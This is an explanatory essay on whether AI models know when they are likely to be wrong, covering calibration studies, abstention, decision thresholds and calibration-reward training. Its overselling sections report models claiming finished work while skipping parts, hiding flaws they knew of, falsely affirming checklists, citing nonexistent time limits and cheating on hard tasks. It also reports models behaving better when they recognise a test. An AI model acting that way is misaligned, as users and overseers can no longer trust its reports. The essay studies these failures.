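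### Do newer models know themselves better?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested a wider range of models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before attempting each of 1,140 short Python tasks, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they would succeed. They had to answer without private reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task first and then reported the result as a prediction.

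Every model was overconfident, but most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, the Claude models started from a low level at making this distinction, and most were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will predict its own success more accurately.

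Barkan and colleagues then had ten models work through 499 longer software tasks and estimate their chance of success after every step. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling apart tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail at the end than after the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. The reasoning models did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped separate the two groups, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail.

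In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude's confidence fell during the work. The models and tasks differed from those in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, but the set-up may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues showed a partial record of the work to a second copy of the model and told it to consider signs of confusion. If the way of asking can determine whether confidence rises or falls, users should not read much into a change in either direction.

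People may be no better than AI assistants at telling when they are likely to fail. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models matched or beat humans at telling their own right answers from wrong ones, on trivia and on interpreting drawings. Nobody has a human baseline for long coding tasks.

All these predictions concern the message "I am probably wrong". Neither experiment asked a model to predict how much it would help.

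### When only part of the work gives feedback

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested coding agents on office work rather than software problems. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock and staff, and gave the agent 20 scenarios. In one, two customers need office chairs by different dates and on different budgets, and the agent has to divide the stock, order parts and keep a profit margin of at least 25%. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 and carried out the tasks by writing code.

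With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on the easy scenarios and did poorly on the hardest. Whatever the result, it "almost always reported success". This is more an observation than a measurement, because Ivanov and colleagues tested few scenarios and did not count how often it did so. They also work for a company that builds agents.

When the agent's code contained a wrong field name, the program returned an error and the agent fixed it. When the code ran but did the wrong thing, no error prompted the agent to fix it. For instance, the company's rules allowed orders only from American suppliers, but the agent selected suppliers whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern" instead of checking their addresses. The agent seems to have treated the absence of errors as success, which is reasonable only when the code has good tests.

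In research, too, an analysis script that crashes gets fixed, but one that compares the wrong two groups still runs and produces a chart, so the error can go unnoticed.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described at length how AIs oversell their work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026. They present it as more complete, correct or useful than it is. Greenblatt saw this mainly on large, difficult tasks that were hard to check with a program.

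Claude Opus 4.5 often left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then reported that it had finished. When Greenblatt gave it a small research project that involved reproducing a published result, it skipped substantial parts without saying so. Its final reports on such tasks were typically long lists of what it had done. The missing parts tended to be the tricky ones, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete.

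Models also failed to report flaws they could easily find. Greenblatt had one build a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, but each question already contained the answer to an intermediate step, which made the set useless. The model displayed a sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it immediately when Greenblatt asked whether it noticed any issues. Another time, a model merged several attempts at a problem, one of which had got its high score by cheating. The model disclosed this only when Greenblatt asked.

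Greenblatt had almost never seen a model report, without being prompted, that it was unsure whether it had done a good job. When a model failed outright, it usually attributed the failure to something outside its control, and it sometimes described a task as impossible when it was only hard.

Having a second copy of the model review the work helps somewhat. Greenblatt found such reviews reasonable in simple cases if the reviewer was told to distrust the write-up. But a persuasive write-up sometimes swayed the reviewer, and reviewers often missed cheating unless they were told what kind to look for. Kaddour and colleagues describe the same anchoring with patches instead of reports.

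#### What the account rests on

Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from one person's heavy use of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with other people's impressions. Greenblatt gives hardly any rates, but does report that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on certain kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic score. Greenblatt also says the problems were more common than in ordinary use because the agents ran unattended for long periods near the limit of their abilities.

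Other users recognised the pattern. One replied that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then said the test had already been failing, almost always without checking. Another quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who had asked Claude for a plot with uncertainty bands. Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. The replies show that Greenblatt is not the only user to have this problem, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to reply to such a post.

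#### The proposed cause

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade this kind of work during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader's scores determine which behaviour becomes more common. When the task is code with good tests, the grader detects missing parts. When the task is a research report, the grader is another model or a person with limited time, and sees mainly the report. The model will then lose points for a part it tried and visibly failed, but may lose none for a part it quietly skipped. If it admits "I am not sure the second analysis is right", it directs the grader to the weakest part of the report. Over many thousands of tasks, such training would teach a model to avoid visible failures and leave out such admissions.

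This explanation is plausible, but Greenblatt presents it as a guess, and people outside the companies can't inspect the grading. If it is right, overselling should be worst where checking is hardest, which fits what Greenblatt saw. But a lack of skill would produce nearly the same pattern, since tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do.

### Lack of skill or trained habit?

Models readily admit their failures when asked, which is the best evidence that not reporting them is a habit. A model that immediately answers "no" when asked whether it followed all the instructions had that information, or could get it at once, and did not pass it on. Greenblatt also tried to stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early by requiring it to state that the whole checklist was complete before it could finish. It sometimes stated this falsely, and at other times cited time limits that did not exist. These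 behaviors don't look like an inability to do the task.

Other examples look more like poor judgment. When given a hard problem with complicated constraints, the models often relaxed the constraints until the result had no value, apparently without detecting it. Greenblatt concedes that many cases could be either.

An employee of an AI company accepted much of the account but objected to its tone. The employee argued that current models generally admit mistakes when asked and don't plan to conceal them, which is better than many people had feared. Greenblatt agreed that models admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't plan to conceal them. Someone else doubted that it was useful to separate failures of motive from failures of ability. Another respondent worried more about ability, because users notice when a model skips work, but a model that honestly does its best on a problem beyond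 its ability may produce something that looks good to everyone, including the model.

The two bodies of evidence suggest that whether it helps a user to ask depends on the question. Greenblatt usually got a true answer to "Did you do everything I asked?", which is about the model's own actions. Kaddour and colleagues asked a version of "Is this right?", which is about the world, 100 times per model and got answers barely better than chance. So a student should ask an assistant which checks it skipped, and can put some trust in the reply. Asking whether the recommended proposal will work is much less likely to reveal something the assistant was holding back.

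Pressing harder for faults also has a drawback. Someone who runs a software security company replied to Greenblatt that models asked to find vulnerabilities are strongly inclined to report something, and when there is nothing to find, they accurately describe things that are not problems. A student who asks "What is wrong with this proposal?" will get a list whether or not the proposal is sound.

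### What has changed since then

Developers now measure some of this themselves. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases on one test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement on a problem close to the one Greenblatt complained about. However, Sonnet 4.6 is a smaller model from an older generation, so the comparison does not show how much better Fable 5 is than the Opus models Greenblatt used. Coding is also an easier case than judgment-heavy research.

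*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the same system card's review of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic, which found six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Without a rate for these failures, one can't say whether they contradict the 4.6% figure or are what that rate would produce across a company's daily work, but they do show that the behaviour continued into the summer of 2026.

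OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but such flags can cover far more than overselling, so the result is only weak evidence of whether Astra reports its own doubts.

In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year and a 45% chance that they would almost vanish, on tasks as demanding for the new models as the old tasks were for the old ones. Greenblatt was more confident that models would no longer stop early than that they would no longer oversell their work. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists turns that end before the work is done among the things a user may run into, so early stopping has not vanished. Greenblatt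 thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on judgment-heavy work.

A newer reason to be careful with developers' scores is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's automated audits, a judge linked the model's awareness of being in a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has published little on how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A low rate of dishonest summaries in a test might therefore underestimate the rate in work that doesn't look like a test, such as the student's.

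#### Useful and still wrong about its own ideas

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a biology safety test in which experts had 16 hours to work on a demanding project with help from Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

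Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

If the participants and graders are right, the model would have been wrong to say that it added little. It could accurately have warned that its plan would probably not work as written. It also overestimated its own originality, a judgment that a student looking for a research idea would very much like to rely on. An assistant could not express all this with a single confidence rating.

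### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that a careful person would not answer outright, for example because nobody knows the answer, or because the question leaves out something essential or assumes something false. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, including on mathematics and science. Those models are long out of date, but the drop was worrying because almost every leading model since then has had such training.

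Newer models do somewhat better on at least one part of the problem, rejecting false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's spring 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected 80% of false premises on a test that Anthropic had deliberately made harder. Opus 4.6 rejected 76% and the small Haiku 4.5 about 57%.

The same model scored 95.4% on MASK, which tests whether models assert things they believe to be false when pressured to. The two tests differ in difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But they fit the idea that leading models now seldom state what they believe to be untrue, and more often fail to detect that something is wrong with a question. MASK would also miss most of what Greenblatt described, because a model that omits a flaw from its report has asserted nothing false.

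A student's question can easily contain a false premise, such as "Why does this method work better on small data sets?" when it doesn't. An expert can write a test question like that and score the reply. It is much harder to score whether a model should have declined to choose between two proposals, because declining is right only if the model had no useful basis for choosing.

Barkan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to the student's situation, because declining a job meant giving up a chance to earn money. They offered each model a series of nine coding jobs. A success earned one dollar, a failure cost one dollar, and a refusal earned nothing. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every job, or accepting jobs at random, would earn nothing on average. After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

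Some models became more selective after failing at jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and earned about nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had some ability from the start to tell which jobs it could do, and that ability did not improve. It benefited from this ability only after a few failures made it stop accepting almost every job.

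Every model also kept predicting a success rate above 50% after failing half the time. Their decisions were consistent with the confidence they stated, so the bad decisions came from the inflated estimates. Lower and better estimates would therefore probably lead to better decisions about when to decline. But the models in this experiment were told after every job whether they had succeeded. An assistant that advises on research proposals could give the same kind of bad advice for a year before the first project failed.

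## When should an assistant answer, warn or step back?

To decide whether to answer, an assistant needs to know how bad a mistake would be, even if it already knows its chance of being right. Suppose a right answer has a value of 1, a wrong answer has a value of −c, and not answering has a value of 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c, which is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

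The threshold can be very low or quite high. If a correct diagnosis of a crashed training run saves a newcomer two working days (960 minutes) and a wrong one wastes five minutes, c is about 0.005, and any guess with more than a half-percent chance of being right is worth offering. If good advice on a research project saves a student one month and bad advice wastes three, c is 3 and the threshold is 75%, so an assistant that is only 60% sure should withhold its advice.

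The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged one instead of guessing. Engineers call this choice the reject option. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome (a misreading, a rejection and a correct reading), and the threshold above is the special case in which those losses are c, 0 and −1.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state the same rule as a confidence target. They propose adding an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Putting c = t/(1 − t) into c/(1 + c) gives t, so the two rules are identical. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper gives 2 for the middle one, which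 is a slip.)

Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. With c = 0 the threshold is 0, and every guess is worth making, because some answer must have a chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine, including SWE-bench, which scores software patches, gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still rank below a fair answer with invented details.

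When a test penalizes wrong answers no more than blank ones, a model that guesses when unsure will tend to outscore one that knows the same things but abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who compete on such scores end up with models that always behave as if they were taking an exam. They think adding a few honesty tests would not change this as long as the main leaderboards still reward guessing, so they want the existing tests to include openly stated confidence targets. If the penalty for wrong answers is stated, a single model can do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers, whereas if the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model wins.

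The proof shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of models' overconfidence comes from this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, because they favour confident wording whether or not the answer is correct. This bias could matter more for research advice, which often has no answer key and therefore no test whose scoring could be changed.

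Confidence targets also do little when there are only two options. An assistant that picks the likelier of two proposals has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a target of 50% it would practically always answer. If it thought its pick was probably wrong, it should recommend the other proposal instead, so the lowest confidence it can sensibly report is 50%.

### What the user would do without an answer

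The classical rule gives silence a value of 0, but a student who gets no answer will still choose a proposal. If the student alone would be right with probability q, silence is worth q − (1 − q)c to them. Following the assistant is worth p − (1 − p)c. Subtracting one from the other gives

(p − q)(1 + c).

The sign of this depends only on whether p is larger than q. A more harmful mistake makes the choice matter more, but it no longer affects whose judgment to follow. If reading and checking the answer takes k worth of the user's time and effort, in the same units, then p must exceed q by more than k/(1 + c).

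This condition determines when an assistant should say "you would do as well without me", and it can conflict with a confidence target. The answers to the experienced statistician in the earlier example meet even a 90% target but add nothing. The guess about the newcomer's crashing run is useful even though it misses a 50% target.

An assistant can estimate p from its past results on similar tasks. It usually knows far less about q, because q depends on the user, and the assistant may have seen only a couple of their messages.

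### A researcher and an assistant choose between proposals

Suppose a researcher working alone picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time, and the assistant picks it 60% of the time. Both figures come from TASTE, the test of research proposals described earlier. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when one is wrong about a pair, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong.

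Suppose first that the assistant is equally reliable on every pair. The researcher and the assistant agree on 55% of pairs, and the researcher is right on 83% of those. They disagree on the other 45%. Only the researcher is right in 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.308 of all cases, and only the assistant is right in 0.23 × 0.60 = 0.138. The researcher is therefore right in 69% of disagreements and should never switch to the assistant's choice, so the assistant adds nothing if the only decision is which proposal to pursue.

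Now suppose the assistant's 60% accuracy is an average. It is right on 90% of one quarter of the pairs and 50% of the rest, and it can tell which pairs belong to that quarter. A researcher who follows it only on that quarter, and relies on their own 77% accurate judgment for the rest, will be right 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.77 = 80% of the time. The assistant's overall accuracy hasn't changed, so the three-point gain comes entirely from its telling the researcher when its advice is worth following.

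This does not require exceptional discrimination. The assistant's AUROC in this example is 0.66, close to the 0.64 that Claude Opus 4.5 reached on coding tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. But an assistant with a similar AUROC can also be useless. One that is right 75% of the time on two fifths of the pairs and 50% of the time on the rest also averages 60%, and its AUROC is 0.63. Its accuracy never exceeds the researcher's 77%, so its advice should still never change a choice.

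#### If the errors are not independent

In practice, people and models make overlapping errors, partly because they read the same literature. The quarter of pairs on which the assistant is reliable may just be the easy ones. If the researcher is also right on 90% of those pairs, following the assistant on them gains nothing.

When the assistant and the researcher tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. In the extreme case, the assistant makes every mistake the researcher makes, plus some of its own. They agree on 83% of pairs, and the researcher is right on only 72% of those, compared with 77% of all pairs. Agreement should therefore make the researcher slightly less confident, although most people would probably find it reassuring.

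### Too many warnings, and too few

The table is for a newcomer who, unlike the researcher, can only guess between proposals. The assistant is the same one, which is 90% reliable on a quarter of the pairs. Users are assumed to follow every recommendation that has no warning and ignore every one that does.

| Share of answers with a warning | Newcomer (50% alone) | Experienced researcher (77% alone) |
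|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half, all of them coin tosses | 60% | 74% |
| Three quarters, exactly the coin tosses | 60% | 80% |
| Seven eighths, including half of the reliable answers | 55% | 79% |
| All | 50% | 77% |

Too few warnings hurt the experienced researcher, who follows bad advice instead of their own better judgment. When the assistant warns on only half of its answers, the researcher does worse than when working alone. Missing warnings don't hurt the newcomer, who would have been guessing on those pairs anyway. With too many warnings, the researcher loses about two points at most before the assistant becomes useless, but the newcomer loses half of the available gain.

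Any fixed level of caution will therefore suit one group better than the other. People respond to warnings less neatly than this table suggests, and some may ignore them altogether, but the table still shows why hedging isn't always safe. An assistant that hedges on everything rarely says anything false, but its users spend time reading answers that don't help them. Users with the least judgment of their own to fall back on lose the most.

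It seems better for the assistant to state how its judgment compares with that of experienced researchers than to guess how experienced each user is. It will sometimes guess wrong, and a specialist would be annoyed to be told to consult a specialist. The assistant could instead say: "On choices like this I match experienced researchers about 60% of the time. They match each other 77% of the time." A newcomer should then give the assistant's answer more weight than their own, and a specialist should give it less. The numbers have to come from the developer's tests, since models are poor at estimating their own success rates.

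The stronger claim, "you would do as well without me", needs evidence about the particular user, which the conversation sometimes supplies. If the student has already written a comparison of the two proposals and the assistant's draft reply makes the same points, the assistant can truthfully say that it has nothing to add. It has no basis for saying so if the student has only asked "Which is better?"

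### What to offer besides a verdict

Kalai and colleagues sort a model's responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", but acknowledge that these categories are incomplete because a model can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. For the student with two proposals, several of these replies are better than a bare recommendation.

An assistant that gives a verdict with a warning still passes on whatever information the verdict contains. Even the assistant that is 60% reliable on every pair raises the researcher's confidence from 77% to 83% if it agrees and lowers it to 69% if it disagrees. That shift is too small to change which proposal the researcher would pick today, but it can help them decide whether to investigate further. However, some users will remember the verdict and forget the warning.

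An assistant can reasonably give considerations without a verdict when it has relevant knowledge but weighs it badly. Several models seemed to weigh badly in TASTE, where their choices followed importance more than novelty, although novelty was the better guide to the researchers' preferences. A researcher could use the model's remarks about novelty and do the weighing alone. A newcomer may not be able to, and six considerations on each side could leave them no better off.

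An assistant should ask a question only if some plausible reply would change its recommendation. If a student is choosing between a safe proposal and an ambitious one, the answer to "Do you need a result before May?" may decide which one to recommend. Asking "What are your goals?" often just hands the work back to the student, even though it sounds considerate.

Often the most useful reply is to suggest a short test. Suppose that choosing the worse proposal wastes 26 weeks, and that pilot studies of both proposals take four weeks in total and raise the chance of choosing correctly to 90%. For a researcher who is 77% sure, the pilots save 0.13 × 26 = 3.4 weeks on average, less than the four weeks they take. If the assistant agrees with the researcher, the pilots save only 1.7 weeks. If it disagrees, the researcher's confidence falls to 69% and the pilots save 5.4 weeks, so they are worth running.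 In this example, the assistant's advice should never directly change the researcher's choice, but running the pilots only when it disagrees still saves about three working days on average.

Declining gives up all of this. It makes sense when the user would follow the advice regardless of any warning and would have chosen better alone, or when the assistant has nothing specific to contribute. A researcher who accepts every verdict from the 60% assistant loses 17 points of accuracy. Declining would prevent that loss, but so would leaving out the verdict and still suggesting a pilot study.

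An assistant can combine these replies. It might tell the student, "I lean towards the second proposal, but on choices like this I do only a little better than chance. The first depends on data you may not be able to get, so I'd ask the owner before you decide." This takes a few seconds to read and gives the student a rough success rate, one consideration and something to do that afternoon.

### When to speak up during the work

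The best time to warn depends on what the user can still do. A warning can save the whole task if it comes before a long task begins, but at the end it can only stop the user from relying on the result. Waiting also seems to help little, since the models in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment were no better at distinguishing successes from failures after the work than before it.

When the task is to choose between proposals, the assistant could ask which one the researcher prefers before giving its own view. The calculations above assume that the researcher and the assistant judge independently. If the researcher reads the recommendation first and is swayed by it, the two will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the choice is right. The assistant would also learn something about q from the researcher's answer. But it must form its own view before reading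 that answer, or it may echo the researcher.

#### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports when an assistant stops on its own, based on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster.

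This is thin evidence for Anthropic's view that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. Complex tasks contain more decisions than simple ones, so an agent that stopped at random points would also ask more questions on them. To establish that calibration, Anthropic would have to show that Claude asks more often on tasks it would otherwise get wrong. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers.

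The reasons for stopping are more informative. In 35% of cases Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, missing credentials or access for 12%, and approval before an action for 11%. (Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups.)

When Claude stops, it most often does so to leave a judgment to the user. This is right when the choice depends on what the user wants, or when the user knows more than Claude does. But a newcomer who asked for help because they couldn't choose is better served by a recommendation than by a list of three approaches.

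None of these five reasons is that the user can manage without Claude. Users sometimes decided that themselves. 7% of their interruptions came when they had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% when they wanted to take the next step themselves. The largest share, 32%, were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude might have prevented some of these by asking first, but we can't tell from the data how many.

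New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something goes wrong.

This makes early questions more valuable to experienced users. By January 2026, the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If the user is away, a question five minutes in may hold up the work for the next forty. An agent should ask what it can before it starts. If a doubt comes up later, the agent can often note its assumption, continue with the parts that don't depend on it, and put the assumption at the top of its report. It should stop and wait if a wrong assumption would waste most of the remaining work or lead to something the user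 can't undo.

These figures come from one product and models from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly all the work was software, where a user can often see within minutes whether a question was worth asking. Nobody has published similar counts for research advice.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave and that cover uncertainty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's document in October 2026. Honesty is one of the document's five main values and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

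The Spec is more concrete about when to ask. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. In the Spec's example, an agent that pays invoices automatically checks with the user before paying if the bank details have changed.

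*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model, when advising a user, to raise overlooked considerations and help them reflect. The model should not act as though the user has already made a choice, even if it expects them to make it eventually. This supports giving the student reasons with any recommendation and leaving the choice to them.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The invoice example has this problem. Almost everyone would want to be asked about changed bank details, because the question takes seconds and a mistake could lose the whole payment. The example gives little guidance to an assistant that is 60% sure which proposal is better, where the right choice is much less obvious.

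Earlier versions of the Model Spec treated expressing uncertainty more as a way to limit harm. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed it among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes, and told models to be explicit when they could not carry out an instruction. In the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, expressing uncertainty was only a "guideline", the weakest kind of default. Context alone can override a guideline, so a model might have left out its doubts when a user seemed to want a short, confident answer.

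The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and honest about what it did and did not do. It also treats needless caveats as a fault, which is a useful limit on warnings to the newcomer in the table above. Finally, it asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. That rule is about tasks Claude will not or cannot do, so it doesn't cover an assistant that can compare two proposals, but no better than the student can.

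Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. This overall score covers everything from harmful requests to the quality of the work, so it could be high even if the models handle uncertainty poorly.

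Most of these rules are about telling users "I may be wrong". One of the Spec's new rules comes closer to addressing added value, although OpenAI wrote it for a different purpose. Cornelißen reports that, under this rule, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, meaning the model's use of what it remembers about them. A similar rule for research advice would be that users should never have to wonder whether they would have decided better without the assistant. Developers can check the first rule by asking the same question with the memories switched on and off, but to check the second they would need to know how well people decide when they work alone.

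## How can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Models that reason step by step learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning. When the tasks have an answer key, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6, whether it states a confidence of 5%, 60% or 100%. Because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, this training does nothing to correct it. It also favors guessing over not answering, as most tests do.

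Damani and colleagues used this ordinary reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but afterwards it gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as for a model that always claims certainty and is right 63% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance.

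*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT EECS, at the researchers' own university, quotes study co-lead Isha Puri as saying that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. The results support this only for unfamiliar tasks. On HotpotQA, which the model had trained on, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. On six sets of questions it had not trained on, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

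### Putting confidence into the reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its answer, then a short analysis of where it could be wrong, then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)².

If the model states confidence q, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%.

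If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right, which gives an average score of p². A model with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

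A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated and avoids the penalty, but it earns 0. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is more than 0 if there is any chance of success. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

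The incentive to improve is weak on hard tasks, though. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to this one. A developer can correct for that by giving correctness more weight. If a right answer counts 2 instead of 1, the expected reward for an honest report is p² + p, where p is the chance of success, and the same improvement adds 0.13. The model still earns the highest expected reward by reporting its true chance of success.

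### Why the penalty needs a limit

The squared gap is one of many proper scoring rules, and not all of them work here. A common alternative is the logarithmic penalty, which charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On its own it also rewards honest reporting. Combined with a reward of 1 for being right, it gives an honest model an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

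A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect to earn 0.10 − 0.23 − 0.09, or about −0.22. It does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer at zero confidence, which carries no penalty and earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, squared penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
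| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Wrong on purpose, zero confidence | 0 | 0 |

The logarithmic reward stays below zero until the chance of being right reaches about 65%. An assistant that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time could therefore earn more by naming a proposal that doesn't exist. Giving correctness more weight reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with a limited penalty avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight.

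They also tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence if it was very unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to answer −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

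On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate than the squared one (59.5% compared with 62.1%). Damani and colleagues think collapse depends on the data and the model's size. Another reason may be that the guessing game offered the model an answer it could exploit and HotpotQA did not, since a model can only learn to exploit an answer that it sometimes tries.

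Leaving out the reward for correct answers is worse. A model trained only to minimize the squared gap between its stated confidence and its correctness soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of 20,000 HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, and with a separate classifier of the same size trained to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

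| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

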